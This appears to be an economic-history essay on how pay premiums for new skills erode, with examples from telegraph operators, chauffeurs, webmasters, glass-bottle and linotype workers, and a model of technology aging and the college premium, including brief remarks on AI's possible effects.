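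The Bureau of Labor compared Western Union's pay in 19 cities in 1883 and 1908. The average operator earned less in 1908 in 14 of them, even though most other American workers had won large raises over that period. A simple average across the cities fell from about $72 a month to about $68. Pay fell furthest where it had been high, from $83 to $70 in New Orleans and from $81 to $67 in Nashville. All five cities where pay rose had been among the seven lowest-paying in 1883. This fits with operators moving to better-paid cities until the local shortages disappeared, although a national company making its pay more uniform could have had the same effect.

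The year 1908 was a poor one for the comparison because operators had lost another strike in 1907, a business depression followed, and Western Union practically withdrew a 10% raise it had granted that February. Adding the 10% back would put the 1908 average at about $75, slightly above the 1883 figure. It is therefore safer to say that operators' pay stagnated for 25 years while other workers' pay rose than to say that operators' pay fell.

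Too few operators worked on automatic machines for the machines to have held down everyone's pay for a generation. By 1908 both companies had machines that sent and printed messages automatically and took little skill to operate. In one city nearly two-thirds of the Morse operators earned $70 to $85 a month, while two-thirds of the machine operators earned $25 to $40. But in April 1907 Western Union reported only 73 machine operators in the cities the Bureau studied, compared with 3,481 Morse operators, so machine operators were about 2% of the total.

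After the 1907 strike, hiring women had a clearer effect than machines did. Between April 1907 and April 1908, the number of men working Western Union's Morse keys fell from 2,833 to 2,006, while the number of women rose from 648 to 657, raising women's share from 19% to 25%. The company had taken back nearly all the women but left many men without jobs, and the Bureau found that women had replaced men in some cases.

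The teleprinter, a keyboard machine that automatically types a message at the other end of the line, came later still. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 1932) found that the main news agencies employed 1,114 Morse operators in 1915, when they first installed teleprinters, 1,549 in 1922 and only 586 by 1931. Even then, Morse operators earned more than people who worked the teleprinters. Schools, new hiring and weak bargaining power had held back the operators' pay decades before teleprinters replaced most of them.

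### Why some adjustments take decades

Newcomers learned telegraphy quickly enough that pay was already falling while traffic was still doubling. Other technologies have taken much longer to attract workers. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) attributes the difference to skill specificity, meaning how much the skills a technology needs differ from those used in the rest of the economy.

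Researchers compared two periods in the United States. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for workers such as machinists and toolmakers. After 1980, information and communications technology raised demand for workers such as scientists, instructors and managers. They measured each occupation's exposure by how many of its workers were in manufacturing, or in industries that spent heavily on the newer technology. They followed men's employment for forty years in each period.

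Employment in the exposed occupations rose strongly between 1900 and 1920, while pay in manufacturing barely rose compared with other work. After 1980, pay in the exposed occupations rose within ten years, but their share of employment did not start growing until after 2000, and the total shift over forty years was half as large as after 1900. Relative pay then drifted back down. Workers already in these occupations had about twenty years of extra pay before enough newcomers arrived to bring it down.

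The newcomers were mostly young. Older men hardly moved into the computer-heavy occupations, and the employment response among men under 30 was 124% larger than among men aged 30 to 64. After 1900 the difference was only 21%. Autor and colleagues also find that, in recent data, people under 30 are the most likely to hold new job titles, even compared with others in the same occupation.

To measure how far apart two occupations are, Adão and colleagues compared their mixes of manual, routine and cognitive tasks:

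D(o, o′) = Σ x(o,v) · log [x(o,v) / x(o′,v)], summed over the three kinds of task v

Here x(o,v) is the weight of task v in occupation o, and the distance D is zero if the two mixes are identical. For example, a job that is 60% cognitive, 20% manual and 20% routine has a distance of 0.02 from a job with a 50–25–25 mix and 0.38 from a job with a 20–40–40 mix. By this measure, the occupations that gained most from computers were unusually far from the rest of the economy in 1980, whereas those that gained from manufacturing in 1900 were not. Among occupations exposed to computers, those with more distant tasks added fewer workers, but their pay rose more.

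The researchers then built a model in which older workers can change occupations only if their skills transfer, while young people choose their skills based on all the extra pay they expect in future. When existing workers can't change occupations, the model reproduces the slow adjustment after 1980, which corresponds to the 30% raise in the earlier example. Letting them change occupations, with nothing else altered, reproduces the fast adjustment after 1900, which corresponds to the 10% raise. In the model, when skills transfer poorly, pay rises sooner and draws in the young more strongly, but they take years to replace older workers.

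Slow growth in demand, with firms taking longer to adopt computers, does not explain the difference, because pay would then have risen slowly too, and it rose decades before employment did. Immigration does not explain it either, because the results are almost the same for native-born men alone. The evidence on distance is weaker. There are no comparable task data for 1900, so the researchers applied later task descriptions to the earlier jobs, and three kinds of task are a crude summary of what people know. The pay evidence for the early period covers manufacturing as a whole, because the census did not record income before 1940. With only two periods to compare, some other difference between them could be responsible.

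Some separate evidence suggests that existing workers can move quickly into new kinds of work. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties. By 1950, people who had been working in those counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely to hold a new job title than similar workers elsewhere, according to Autor and colleagues. The gain was modest, since about 5.7% of the workers in the comparison held such a title, but it reached existing workers within ten years.

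Telegraph companies had also unintentionally prepared Morse operators for the teleprinter. By 1908 they required Morse operators at all their main offices to type incoming messages, so those who later moved to teleprinters already knew how to use a keyboard. In Britain, *Modern Telegraph Service* (1938) says that older operators who retrained on teleprinters may have felt outmatched by school leavers, but that most of them could now work fast when they had to. Because teleprinter work was similar to ordinary typing, employers also had plenty of other people to hire, which helps explain why it paid less than Morse.

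## How a premium shrinks as the technology gets easier to use

Telegraph operators' pay suffered when more people learned Morse code, but teleprinter work paid less because the machine did the coding. This standardization can remove more of a premium than newcomers can. In the earlier example of a $400 premium, newcomers could compete away the $300 of scarcity rent but not the $100 that covered training. If a tool takes over the skill, employers no longer have to pay the $100 either, and people who have just finished training never recover its cost.

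Pay figures alone rarely show whether a skill is spreading to more people or the tool is taking it over. Training is a better guide. When a skill is spreading, schools fill up and courses stay about the same length. When the tool is taking over the skill, courses get shorter and students eventually stop coming. Both happened to the chauffeur's trade within about 25 years.

### What chauffeurs earned

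The first cars broke down so often that a driver also had to be a mechanic. In 1903 Cadillac advertised that its buyers were getting "a round trip," according to the University of Houston's *The Chauffeur Problem*, which summarizes research by the historian Kevin Borg. Wealthy owners hired chauffeur-mechanics to drive, maintain and fix their cars rather than learn to do repairs themselves, according to The Henry Ford's museum note *Chauffeur with 1914 Renault Limousine*.

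In Chicago in the early 1900s, good private chauffeurs earned $40 to $150 a month plus their keep, according to *A Day with the Chauffeur*, an article from the period. Drivers at transport firms had a union scale of $12 to $15 a week, or about $52 to $65 a month. These drivers knew less about the machines and tended to call for help when one broke down. One young man in the article started at a car dealer's on $12 a week, spent six months studying the machines and worked his way up to $80 a month.

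According to a newspaper item, *Difference In Maintenance*, a chauffeur cost $100 a month plus good quarters, while a man to look after horses cost $20 plus board. The chauffeur was paid five times as much in cash, a gap of 161 log points. But the newspaper took its figures from *The Horseman*, whose readers probably welcomed reports that cars were expensive. The stableman also slept in the stable, so a coachman would be a fairer comparison.

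British figures vary even more. Horner (2021), in *'Much of the horror of motoring is centred on the chauffeur'*, found that one owner in 1903 paid his fourteen-year-old former boot boy 5 shillings a week plus food. In 1914 the writer Henry Sturmey recalled people telling nervous owners, about a decade earlier, that a good chauffeur would cost £5 a week, twenty times the boy's cash wage. That autumn a chauffeur wrote to *The Autocar* that places at £4 a week with board had been easy to find in 1900–05. Another reader replied that he was amazed any employer would have paid that.

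The highest British figures therefore come from memory, and people disputed them even then. Filson Young's 1906 advice book gives a better idea of what mechanical skill was worth because it lists wages for two kinds of chauffeur at the same time. For a small car, he thought any sensible youth with a taste for machinery would do, at 10 to 18 shillings a week. For a large car, he recommended a mechanic, who might cost 60 shillings (£3). The mechanic earned at least three times as much, although some of the gap must reflect age and experience.

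### Why owners resented them

Employers disliked depending on their chauffeurs as much as they disliked paying them. Borg traces the problem to the coachman, who had managed everything to do with a wealthy household's horses. The coachman's employer had usually grown up with horses and could judge his work, but few car owners could judge a repair. Horner notes that they also had little confidence that a new chauffeur would be any better. Even Britain's royal family went through several chauffeurs before it began employing police officers with the right skills.

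Some chauffeurs took advantage of this. American owners often kept their cars in public garages, and chauffeurs had a lot of influence over which one. A chauffeur could often collect 10% of the storage fees, according to Atlas Obscura's *The Insolent Chauffeurs of America's Early Automobile Era*, which draws on an interview with Borg. If a garage refused to pay, some chauffeurs damaged the car and blamed the garage so that the owner would go elsewhere. Others drove theatergoers around in their employers' cars and kept the fares. Borg points out that coachmen had taken commissions too, but their employers understood what was going on.

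These commissions were part of the chauffeur's premium, though wage figures leave them out. They depended on the owner's ignorance as well as on a shortage of chauffeurs, so they could shrink once owners learned enough about cars to question the bills, even if nobody new entered the trade.

The resentment is easier to document than the bad behavior. At a New York hearing in 1909 on a bill to punish joyriders, someone claimed that joyriding chauffeurs caused 90% of car accidents. Horner thinks arrogant chauffeurs were less common than the magazines, novels and advice books of the time suggested, because wealthy people wrote much of that material. Chauffeurs who did their jobs quietly left few records.

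### How cars stopped needing a mechanic on board

Cars improved quickly. In July 1905, 34 cars set out on an 870-mile tour from New York through New England and back, and 27 finished. A participant called the automobile "almost foolproof," according to Flink's *The Car Culture* (1975). Most of the entrants represented car makers, so the tour is weak evidence of how an ordinary owner would have managed. But by 1907 the public had lost interest in reliability runs and was following fuel economy contests. Ford's $600 Model N, and from 1908 the Model T, then brought cars within reach of people who could never have afforded a chauffeur.

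As cars improved, people without mechanical experience could become chauffeurs. In 1903 an instructor at a London school that was retraining coachmen and footmen told *The Strand* magazine that they would never make engineers because they lacked "the brains for machinery." A few years later, as taximeter cabs were replacing horse-drawn ones in New York, large numbers of coachmen were enrolling at a chauffeurs' school there. According to *Coachmen Are Fast Becoming Chauffeurs*, a newspaper report, the modern car no longer needed an experienced mechanic to keep it running, so coachmen were no longer at a disadvantage. When a Devon doctor bought his first car in 1907, his coachman reportedly learned to drive and maintain it in three days. The young man in Chicago had needed six months, though he was learning to work on a range of machines.

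As cars became more reliable, owners could also buy repairs separately from driving. Suppose 50 cars each break down once a day and each repair takes half a day. The breakdowns happen on the road, so every owner needs a mechanic in the car. If each car instead breaks down once every 50 working days, the 50 cars need an average of one repair a day, which one garage mechanic can do in half a day. The owners then need only a driver, and many can drive themselves. Borg similarly says motorists could get mechanical expertise elsewhere. Motoring clubs opened repair shops so that members would not have to rely on their chauffeurs, and garage repair became a lasting trade.

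Schools spread both driving and repair skills. Brokaw and Starr (1918) report in *Putnam's Automobile Handbook* that the automobile school of the West Side YMCA in New York had trained more than 1,000 drivers a year for fourteen years, and nearly 2,500 in the latest year. They taught at the school and wrote the book to make owners "independent of the garage man." They also warned that chauffeurs loafed on the job and conspired with suppliers to push up costs. According to Borg, the US Army's use of motor vehicles in the First World War also spread mechanical knowledge.

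A similar school in Boston opened in 1903, attracted more than 250 people in its first year, and then added driving lessons and other courses. Enrollment in its repair classes fell sharply in the 1920s, when cars were more reliable and service stations more common, and the school closed in 1926, according to HistoryNet. By then owners had less reason to learn repairs, as one would expect once a technology takes less skill to use.

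Horner attributes the collapse in chauffeurs' pay both to cars becoming more standardized and easier to drive and to more chauffeurs entering the labor market. The dates suggest that newcomers caused much of the early fall. Pay was highest from about 1900 to 1905, and £5 a week was out of the question by 1914, but the New York school was still growing in 1917, though some of its students were car owners and the war probably raised the 1917 total. Easier cars also increased the number of newcomers, since coachmen could now do the job.

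The premium shrank while the number of jobs was growing. Around 1908 most car owners in New York State still employed a chauffeur, and by 1911 the United States had about 100,000 chauffeurs for 450,000 cars, according to Atlas Obscura. Regulation did little to protect chauffeurs' pay. In 1909, twelve states and the District of Columbia required every driver to have a license, and seven more states required one only of professional chauffeurs, but in most of these places applicants could get a license by mail. Rules required airlines to employ flight navigators on certain routes, but chauffeurs had no similar protection.

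Early entry did not guarantee a good career. Albert Bradley, a railway fireman, joined the Daimler car company in 1896, when hardly anyone in Britain could drive. He later spent five years as chauffeur to a member of the royal household and then demonstrated cars for another maker. After the war, when he was approaching forty, he had to start again as a bench hand in a car factory. He worked his way up to foreman before the firm failed.

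### Webmasters

Chauffeurs lost the repair work to garages and much of the driving to their employers. The work of webmasters, who ran websites in the 1990s, was divided in a similar way. One webmaster might design the pages, write them in HTML (the code that tells a browser what to display), keep the server running and answer visitors' email. As websites grew, companies gave these tasks to separate designers, developers and operations staff. Meanwhile, programs such as Microsoft's FrontPage, and later WordPress and Wix, let people who knew no HTML build simple sites themselves.

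The tools took over the simple pages first, so the remaining work was harder on average. A small shop no longer needed to hire anyone, but a bank still needed specialists to keep its site secure and connected to its accounts system. Webmasters who became developers could still earn good pay after the title "webmaster" fell out of use, but those who had only built simple pages could not.

This makes pay under a job title a poor measure of what happened to the people who held it. Suppose one webmaster earns $5,000 a month and another earns $3,000, for an average of $4,000. The first becomes a developer earning $6,000, and the second stays a webmaster earning $2,500. Average pay for webmasters has fallen by 37.5%, although the two together now earn $500 more. The division of tasks is easy to trace, but it does not show how large the webmasters' premium was or how quickly it fell.

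### A model in which technologies age

New technologies keep arriving in an economy while older ones get easier to use, and the effect on pay depends on the balance between the two. In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) model this process to explain the college premium, the pay of college graduates relative to that of workers without a degree. They assume that graduates learn to use new technologies faster than other workers, and that this advantage fades as each technology ages. The equations are in an earlier draft, *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025).

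Let u be the age of a technology in years, and m(t − u) the number of technologies that appeared u years before year t. The skill weight α(u), a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a technology of age u relies on graduates, and it falls as u rises. A further weight, s(u), combines two of the draft's terms and measures how widely people use a technology of that age. In the simplest version of the model, graduates' relative pay is:

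D_h = Σ m(t − u) · s(u) · α(u), summed over all ages u

D_l = Σ m(t − u) · s(u) · (1 − α(u)), summed over all ages u

W_h / W_l = [(D_h / D_l) ÷ (h / l)]^(1/σ)

D_h and D_l measure the demand for graduates and for other workers, W_h and W_l are their wages, and h and l are the numbers of each. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with the other when relative pay changes.

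If the pace of invention is constant, m(t − u) is the same number for every age, so it multiplies every term in both sums and cancels when D_h is divided by D_l. An economy that produces 200 new technologies every year therefore has the same college premium as an otherwise identical one that produces 20. The faster economy is richer, but both have the same proportions of young and old technologies, and only those proportions affect the premium.

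A change of pace does affect the premium, because it temporarily changes the proportions of newer and older technologies in use. Suppose each technology lasts three decades and people use all of them equally. The skill weight is 60% in a technology's first decade, 50% in its second and 40% in its third. The pace then doubles from 10 new technologies a decade to 20 and stays there. The last column uses a σ of 1.4, an estimate for switching between graduates and other workers that Hassan and colleagues take from earlier research.

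| | New technologies | In second decade | In third decade | Average skill weight | Graduates' relative pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | starting level |
| First decade after | 20 | 10 | 10 | 52.5% | 7% higher |
| Second decade after | 20 | 20 | 10 | 52% | 6% higher |
| Third decade after | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | starting level |

If the pace then drops back to 10, old technologies are unusually common for a time. The average weight falls to 48%, and graduates' relative pay drops to about 6% below its starting level before eventually recovering. A burst of invention can therefore lower the premium after the burst ends.

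### What the job ads show

To estimate the model, the researchers had to date thousands of technologies and find out who works with them. In the 2025 draft, they looked for two-word phrases that appear often in patents but were not common in English before 1930, and kept those that matched a Wikipedia entry about a technology. They dated each technology to the year when at least 100 patents mentioned its phrase, provided that mentions then doubled within five years. They then searched online job ads for the same phrases.

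The 2026 version traces 6,259 technologies through 300 million job ads, according to NBER. When a technology first appears, 57% of the jobs associated with it require a college degree, and 80 years later 34% do. The number of jobs involving a technology peaks when the technology is 35 years old. The number of new technologies rose from fewer than 30 a year before 1970 to nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s, then fell to about 100 a year by the mid-2000s.

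When Hassan and colleagues feed this burst of invention into the model, the college premium rises by 32% between 1980 and 2010 and then levels off. The actual premium also stopped rising after 2010, which is weak evidence for their account over the rival theory that cheap computers permanently favor graduates. That theory predicts no reversal, but growth in the number of graduates would also hold the premium down. In the 2025 draft, they attributed most of the growth in demand for graduates since 1980 to other changes in production, which had to offset a large rise in the supply of graduates.

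The model also explains some of the differences between places and age groups that a single national trend cannot. New technologies reach dense cities first. In the densest 1% of places, the most common age of a technology in job ads is 34 years, compared with 48 in the less dense half of places. Between 1980 and 2005, the college premium rose by 8.7 log points more in cities than in rural areas, and the model accounts for 6.2 of them. If the model assumes that younger workers learn new technologies faster, it also accounts for half of the extra rise among the young.

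The drop from 57% to 34% is slow. A new technology employs about 133 graduates for every 100 other workers, and an 80-year-old one employs about 52, so the ratio falls by roughly 1.2% a year. Chauffeurs' top pay disappeared in about a decade. Part of the difference is probably due to how the researchers measured education. In the 2025 draft, they scored each ad by the share of graduates in its occupation in 2010, not by the degree requirement in the ad itself. If a job gets easier but stays in the same occupation, its score does not change. A chauffeur ad from 1903 would have scored the same as one from 1913, so this method would have entirely missed what happened to chauffeurs.

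The dates of the technologies are also rough. The draft's table of each year's leading new technology lists USB mass storage for 1950, more than forty years before USB existed, because the search matched an older phrase to the wrong Wikipedia entry. Such random errors tend to make the decline look slower than it is. To check whether old technologies differ from new ones in some way unrelated to age, the researchers followed the same technologies through the years covered by the ads, and they still found a decline.

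Hassan and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that α(u) could fall because technologies become easier to use (standardization) or because knowledge of them spreads (learning), and that both have the same effect in their model. The ad data are not enough to distinguish the two. Treating them as the same is reasonable for explaining the college premium, but the difference matters to an individual worker, because someone whose skill has become common can still earn enough from it to cover the cost of training.

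The number of jobs for graduates can also grow while the degree share falls. If the ratio of graduates to other workers falls at a steady rate, the degree share is about 47% when a technology's use peaks at 35 years. If the technology has five times as many jobs by then as when it was new, the number of jobs for graduates has quadrupled. People who learn a skill early can therefore find plenty of work for decades while its premium shrinks.

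### Two ways AI could move the premium

One can infer from the model that AI could raise or lower the college premium. If AI helps people invent new technologies faster, m rises and so does the premium. If AI makes tools easier to use sooner, α(u) falls faster and the premium shrinks. For example, a language model that can handle a vaguely worded request replaces part of the skill that prompt engineers have been paid for.

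When technologies become standard faster, the effect on graduates' relative pay lasts longer than the effect of a one-time increase in the pace of new technologies. In the three-decade example, if the pace stays at 10 technologies a decade but the skill weights become 60%, 40% and 30%, the average weight drops from 50% to about 43%. Graduates' relative pay ends up about 17% lower for as long as technologies keep becoming standard at the new speed. A one-time doubling of the pace raised relative pay by only 7%, and the gain was gone by the third decade.

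Faster invention would raise the premium permanently only if the pace kept accelerating. If the number of new technologies doubled every decade, there would always be four in their first decade for every two in their second and one in their third. With the original weights, the average would stay at about 54%, and graduates' relative pay would stay about 13% above its starting level. With the faster standardization as well, the average would be exactly 50%, so the two effects would cancel out. The numbers are invented, but they show that forecasting the premium requires estimating how fast technologies are both invented and standardized.

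The college premium is also only a rough guide to pay in a single occupation. Chauffeurs earned their premium without degrees, and it disappeared much faster than the model's slow averages would suggest. For a single job, it is more useful to look at how quickly the tool is reducing the skill required, which training times can help show.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates how AI might affect wages, using a model in which AI can speed up tasks, automate them or simplify them, meaning that it lowers the skill they require. In the model, AI narrows wage inequality and raises average wages whether progress is slow or rapid. Inequality narrows mainly because simplification lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that were previously out of their reach, as cars that were easier to use did for coachmen. It would narrow more if less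 skilled workers didn't face the highest costs of adopting AI. These results concern how AI changes tasks. A faster arrival of new technologies, which raises the premium in Hassan and colleagues' model, would work against the narrowing.

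## What happens when the next machine replaces the operator

When a tool becomes simpler, its operator may lose the pay premium but keep the job, because somebody still has to use the tool. A later machine can eliminate the job too. In American glass factories, one machine created the job of bottle-machine operator in the 1890s, and others had nearly eliminated it by 1924. Operators of the linotype, the keyboard machine that cast type for newspapers, had well-paid work into the 1970s. Flight engineers, who monitored an airliner's engines and systems, were still flying more than thirty years after airlines first argued that domestic flights did not need them. The machines explain part of the difference in how long these jobs lasted, and union contracts and federal rules about who had to be at the controls explain much of the rest.

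### Five factors

Barnett listed five factors that determine how much of their expected premium workers lose when a machine arrives:

1. how fast firms adopt the machine
2. how easily workers can move within the trade
3. how much more customers buy when the machine lowers the price
4. how many hand workers one machine operator replaces
5. how useful the old skill is in running the machine

Barnett concluded that a gradual change spares workers only if the trade stops recruiting and people can move into the remaining vacancies. Suppose a trade has 1,000 workers, 50 of them retire each year, and a machine removes 50 jobs a year for ten years. If the trade takes no apprentices, retirements absorb the whole loss. If it keeps training 50 apprentices a year, 500 people end up without a job. Many workers also couldn't move into the vacancies. Men who had specialized in fruit jars often couldn't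 make beer bottles, and others would not leave a town where they owned a house.

The last three factors fit into a simple formula:

J₁ = J₀ × g × (1 − m + s × m / k)

J₀ and J₁ are the numbers of skilled jobs before and after the machine, g is the new output divided by the old, and m is the machines' share of the new output. One operator produces as much as k hand workers, and s is the share of operators who come from the skilled trade. Suppose a trade starts with 1,000 skilled workers and machines take over half the work. If each operator replaces four hand workers and all the operators come from the trade, 625 skilled jobs remain at the old level of output, and output has to grow by 60% to bring the total back to 1,000. If each operator replaces eighteen hand workers and employers hire unskilled people to run the machines, 500 skilled jobs remain, and output has to double.

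The table applies the factors to five machines that Barnett studied.

| Machine | Years to spread | Hand workers matched by one operator | Output of the trade | Use of the old skill | Skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | about 10 | 4 | grew, partly because of the machine | nearly all of it | number rose |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | about 7 | about 2, later 4 | grew for other reasons | some | few left the trade at first |
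| Stone planer | about 7 | 8 | flat | little | about half left the trade |
| Owens automatic bottle machine | at least 12 | 18 | doubled, mostly for other reasons | none | fell by more than half |
| Bottle-machine feeding device | about 5 | about 8 | fell after Prohibition | little | about a third of operators found work on it |

Rising demand saved workers' jobs less often than economists of the time assumed. Printing was the only case in which the machine itself clearly increased the amount of work. The number of hand workers one operator replaced varied much more from case to case, from two to eighteen. Barnett thought this number and how quickly a machine spread to new products mattered most.

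### Bottle-machine operators

Until the 1890s, teams of three skilled men and four boys made most bottles. Two of the men blew the glass into iron molds and the third shaped the neck. The semi-automatic machine, which large jar makers installed between 1896 and 1898, pressed the top of a jar and blew the rest with compressed air. Its two operators were a gatherer, who took molten glass from the tank, and a presser, who cut it off and worked the lever that controlled the plunger and the air. Together they made about 4,300 quart jars a day, compared with 3,600 for three hand blowers, so output per man rose by about 80%.

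By 1905, American factories had 250 of these machines, doing the work of about 1,500 blowers. Yet the number of hand blowers rose from 6,000 in 1897 to 9,000 in 1905, because bottle production grew by nearly half between 1899 and 1904. Barnett attributed most of this growth to rising consumption of drinks and other bottled goods and to new demand for hygienic glass packaging. Cheaper jars contributed little, since a jar is a small part of the price of its contents.

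The operators' pay started low. The union accepted the piece rate that nonunion factories were already paying, and blowers who moved to the machines probably earned no more than half what they had made before. Output then rose, and the union won a higher rate in 1903. In one chapter, Barnett writes that machine men earned as much as hand blowers on average by 1905. In another, he puts machine men at $4 to $5 a day in 1906 and hand blowers at $7. The second account is easier to believe, because he also reports that the two groups were earning the same by 1914, when hand blowers' pay had dropped to between $4.50 and $5. The operators probably caught up because the blowers' pay fell.

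Even $4 or $5 was much more than unskilled workers earned, since the men who watched the new automatic machines in 1906 made 20 cents an hour. But from 1906, manufacturers fitted semi-automatic machines with a device that cut off the glass automatically, so the machines no longer needed a presser. The union required a newcomer to work for a year as a learner and three more as a gatherer, at 75% of a presser's wage, before becoming a presser. Someone who started in 1902 therefore qualified just as the job began to disappear. By 1917 nearly all semi-automatic machines had a single operator.

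The number of operators in union factories still grew from 630 in 1906 to about 2,000 in 1917, because new versions of the machine could make narrow-necked bottles and took more work from hand blowers. The union welcomed these versions as a way for skilled men to compete with a machine it considered more dangerous, which Michael Owens had put to work in 1904.

The Owens machine sucked the glass out of the furnace and needed no skilled operator. In 1906, the company put the labor cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, compared with $1.47 by hand. In *The Passing of the Glass Blower* (1911), Wheeler, a member of the blowers' union writing in a socialist magazine, put the cost at 11 cents on the machine and about $1.15 by hand after a 20% pay cut. For pint milk bottles, which semi-automatic machines already made, the Owens machine cut the labor cost from 75 cents to 10. By 1917,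 200 Owens machines were running, and one could make as many bottles as 54 hand blowers.

The number of skilled blowers and operators fell from about 10,000 in 1905 (Barnett also gives 9,000) to 4,000 in 1917. By his figures, American factories made about 24 million gross of bottles in 1917, twice as many as in 1905, and Owens machines made nearly half of them. The rest of the industry therefore made about as many bottles as the whole industry had in 1905. Some 2,000 men still blew by hand, and 2,000 operators, each as productive as four blowers, did the work of another 8,000. The Owens machine thus accounted for the growth in output, while the semi-automatic machine eliminated most of the existing jobs. Without the Owens machine, though, that growth would have given work to many of the blowers whom the semi-automatic machine replaced.

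From about 1917, factories began replacing the operators by attaching feeding devices that let molten glass run into the machine by itself. Machines with these devices made about twice as many bottles as the best semi-automatic machine, and an attendant only had to watch. The number of semi-automatic machines in union factories fell from 428 in 1917 to 72 in 1924. Some operators left piecework that paid $8 for an eight-hour day to watch the new devices for twelve hours at 35 cents an hour, or $4.20 a day. The work was lighter, and they did not have to move to another town. The union later won a minimum of 60 cents an hour and preference for its members in hiring, but only about a third of the 2,000 operators found places on the new devices.

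According to Jerome's *The Effects of Mechanization* (1934), the semi-automatic machine saved between 29% and 71% of the labor used in the best hand process, and the automatic machine saved between 86% and 97%. Changes on that scale are unusual. In Jerome's survey of factories, nearly two-thirds of 356 labor-saving changes removed fewer than ten men each. The attachment that replaced the presser is therefore a more typical threat to an operator than the Owens machine.

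### Linotype operators

Each linotype operator did the work of about four hand compositors, twice the ratio of the first bottle machines, yet printers fared much better than glass blowers. Barnett estimated how many compositors the machine could have put out of work by January 1904. About 7,500 linotypes were then running in the United States and Canada. At one operator per machine, they could do the work of 30,000 compositors. Many ran for more than one shift, with three operators for every two machines, which raised the figure to 45,000. Barnett then subtracted 20% because operators worked eight hours instead of ten, which left 36,000.

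Actual losses were far smaller. In 15 New York printing offices, 293 linotypes reduced the number of printers from 1,512 to 968 by 1895, or fewer than two jobs per machine. Most of the new operators were compositors from the same offices. They also set only about 3,400 ems an hour at first (an em is a square of type, the printers' unit of output), compared with the 4,000 to 5,000 that experienced operators reached later.

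After 1897, growing demand more than made up for the remaining losses. Newspapers competed by printing more pages, and every extra page needed typesetting. If they had instead cut prices and sold more copies of the same paper, press operators would have gained work but compositors would not have. An increase in sales helps a group of workers only if it increases the task they do.

The International Typographical Union had decided by 1889 that only trained printers should run the machines. It kept apprentices off them almost entirely, so that compositors who had lost work could learn first. Local unions agreed to reduced pay while a printer was learning, and some bought or rented machines for practice. By 1904, an operator earned about 20% more per hour than a hand compositor had in 1891, but roughly the same per day, because the working day had dropped from ten hours to eight. The publishers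 hardly resisted the shorter day, since they needed most of their typesetters in the last few hours before printing, and the linotype had made it cheap to have plenty of typesetters working then. But the work was harder, because operators had to think much faster than hand compositors.

Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, credited this result to the union's strength. The labor economist John Commons similarly argued that employers could have trained young women to run the machines in three months. Barnett disagreed because nonunion offices and employers in other countries also hired printers. Several publishers had tried unskilled operators and given up. Running the machine used almost everything a compositor knew except where each letter lay in the type case.

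The cost of the machine also made a skilled operator worth hiring. Suppose a linotype costs $4 a day in interest, rent, power and repairs, whoever runs it. A printer who earns $4 a day sets 40,000 ems, and a beginner who earns $2 sets 25,000. The printer's type costs 20 cents per thousand ems and the beginner's costs 24. If the machine were free, the printer's type would cost 10 cents and the beginner's 8, so an employer would choose the beginner. Employers can therefore have reason to pay extra for skill when a machine is expensive and its output depends on the operator, even if they would not for a cheap tool.

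Barnett's evidence from nonunion offices is strong on why printers got the jobs but weaker on how much they earned, because nonunion publishers had to compete with union pay for the same people. The rule probably gave printers better terms and first access to training, while the machine gave employers a reason to accept the rule.

The change was still hard on some printers. Unemployment was heavy from 1894 to 1896, and a business depression made it worse. Many older compositors never became fast enough on the keyboard. Several local unions limited members to five days' work a week so that others could fill in.

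Computer typesetting ended this long run. Once a newspaper could turn its reporters' own typing into finished columns, it no longer needed a second person to key in the text. In 1974, the New York printers' union agreed to let *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate in return for lifetime job guarantees for the printers they already employed. Those printers kept being paid after their skills were no longer in demand, and the trade shrank mainly as people retired or accepted payments to leave. As in the example of 1,000 workers and 50 retirements a year, the agreement could protect existing workers only because the papers stopped recruiting new ones.

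### Unions that resisted the machine

Other unions tried to hold the machines back and mostly lost the work. In the early 1890s, the Flint Glass Workers, a union that shared the bottle trade with the blowers, limited how many jars its members could make on a pressing machine, so a machine jar cost as much in wages as a hand-blown one. The patent owner stopped making jars in his own union factory and licensed the machine to nonunion firms. The two unions then fought until 1913 over whose members should run the machines, and employers sometimes won concessions by playing one off against the other.

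The stone planer, which smoothed blocks and cut moldings, did about as much work in an hour as eight people with hammers and chisels. In 1898 the Chicago stonecutters' union struck to make yards employ four hand cutters for every planer, and settled for two. The next year its members refused to work in any yard that used planers, leaving more than $100,000 worth of machinery idle until after a building strike in 1900. Planers still spread through the rest of the country, and much of the cutting moved to the quarries. By 1915 machines had probably put about half of the country's 20,000 to 25,000 stonecutters out of the trade.

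The stonecutters who remained did surprisingly well. Two combined official wage series show their hourly pay rising by about 29% from 1900 to 1914, nearly as much as the 30% gain for granite cutters, whose work was most similar. Bricklayers gained about 42%. Barnett credited help from other building unions and the settled customs of the trade. The stonecutters' employers also had little money invested in equipment, so they had less reason to demand pay cuts when work was short.

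Bottle manufacturers stood to lose nearly all the value of their hand factories if the work went to the Owens machine. In 1909 they asked the blowers to take a 50% pay cut, arguing that new machines survive their experimental years only because hand labor is expensive. Allen later applied the same reasoning to the power loom, but the bottle manufacturers acted on it too late. Halving the labor cost of a gross of beer bottles would have brought it down to about 73 cents, still seven times the cost on the Owens machine.

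In 1909 the union accepted a 20% pay cut on the bottles most at risk, followed by further cuts in 1912 and 1914. According to Wheeler, who dates the first cut to 1908, the Owens company responded by reducing the royalties it charged bottle makers by 37%. Its costs were so low that it could offset any pay cut the blowers were likely to accept. Barnett found that the pay cuts kept a few hand factories open a little longer but did not noticeably reduce the loss of work.

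The blowers also recruited at the wrong time. Employers liked apprentices because after a year an apprentice produced about as much as a fully trained man, but he earned half the piece rate for five years. In 1907, when work was plentiful, the union let employers take some of the following year's apprentices early. Union factories had 9,627 skilled workers and apprentices that year and 7,005 two years later. Barnett thought that an earlier reform of the apprentice system would have kept a thousand or more men out of a shrinking trade.

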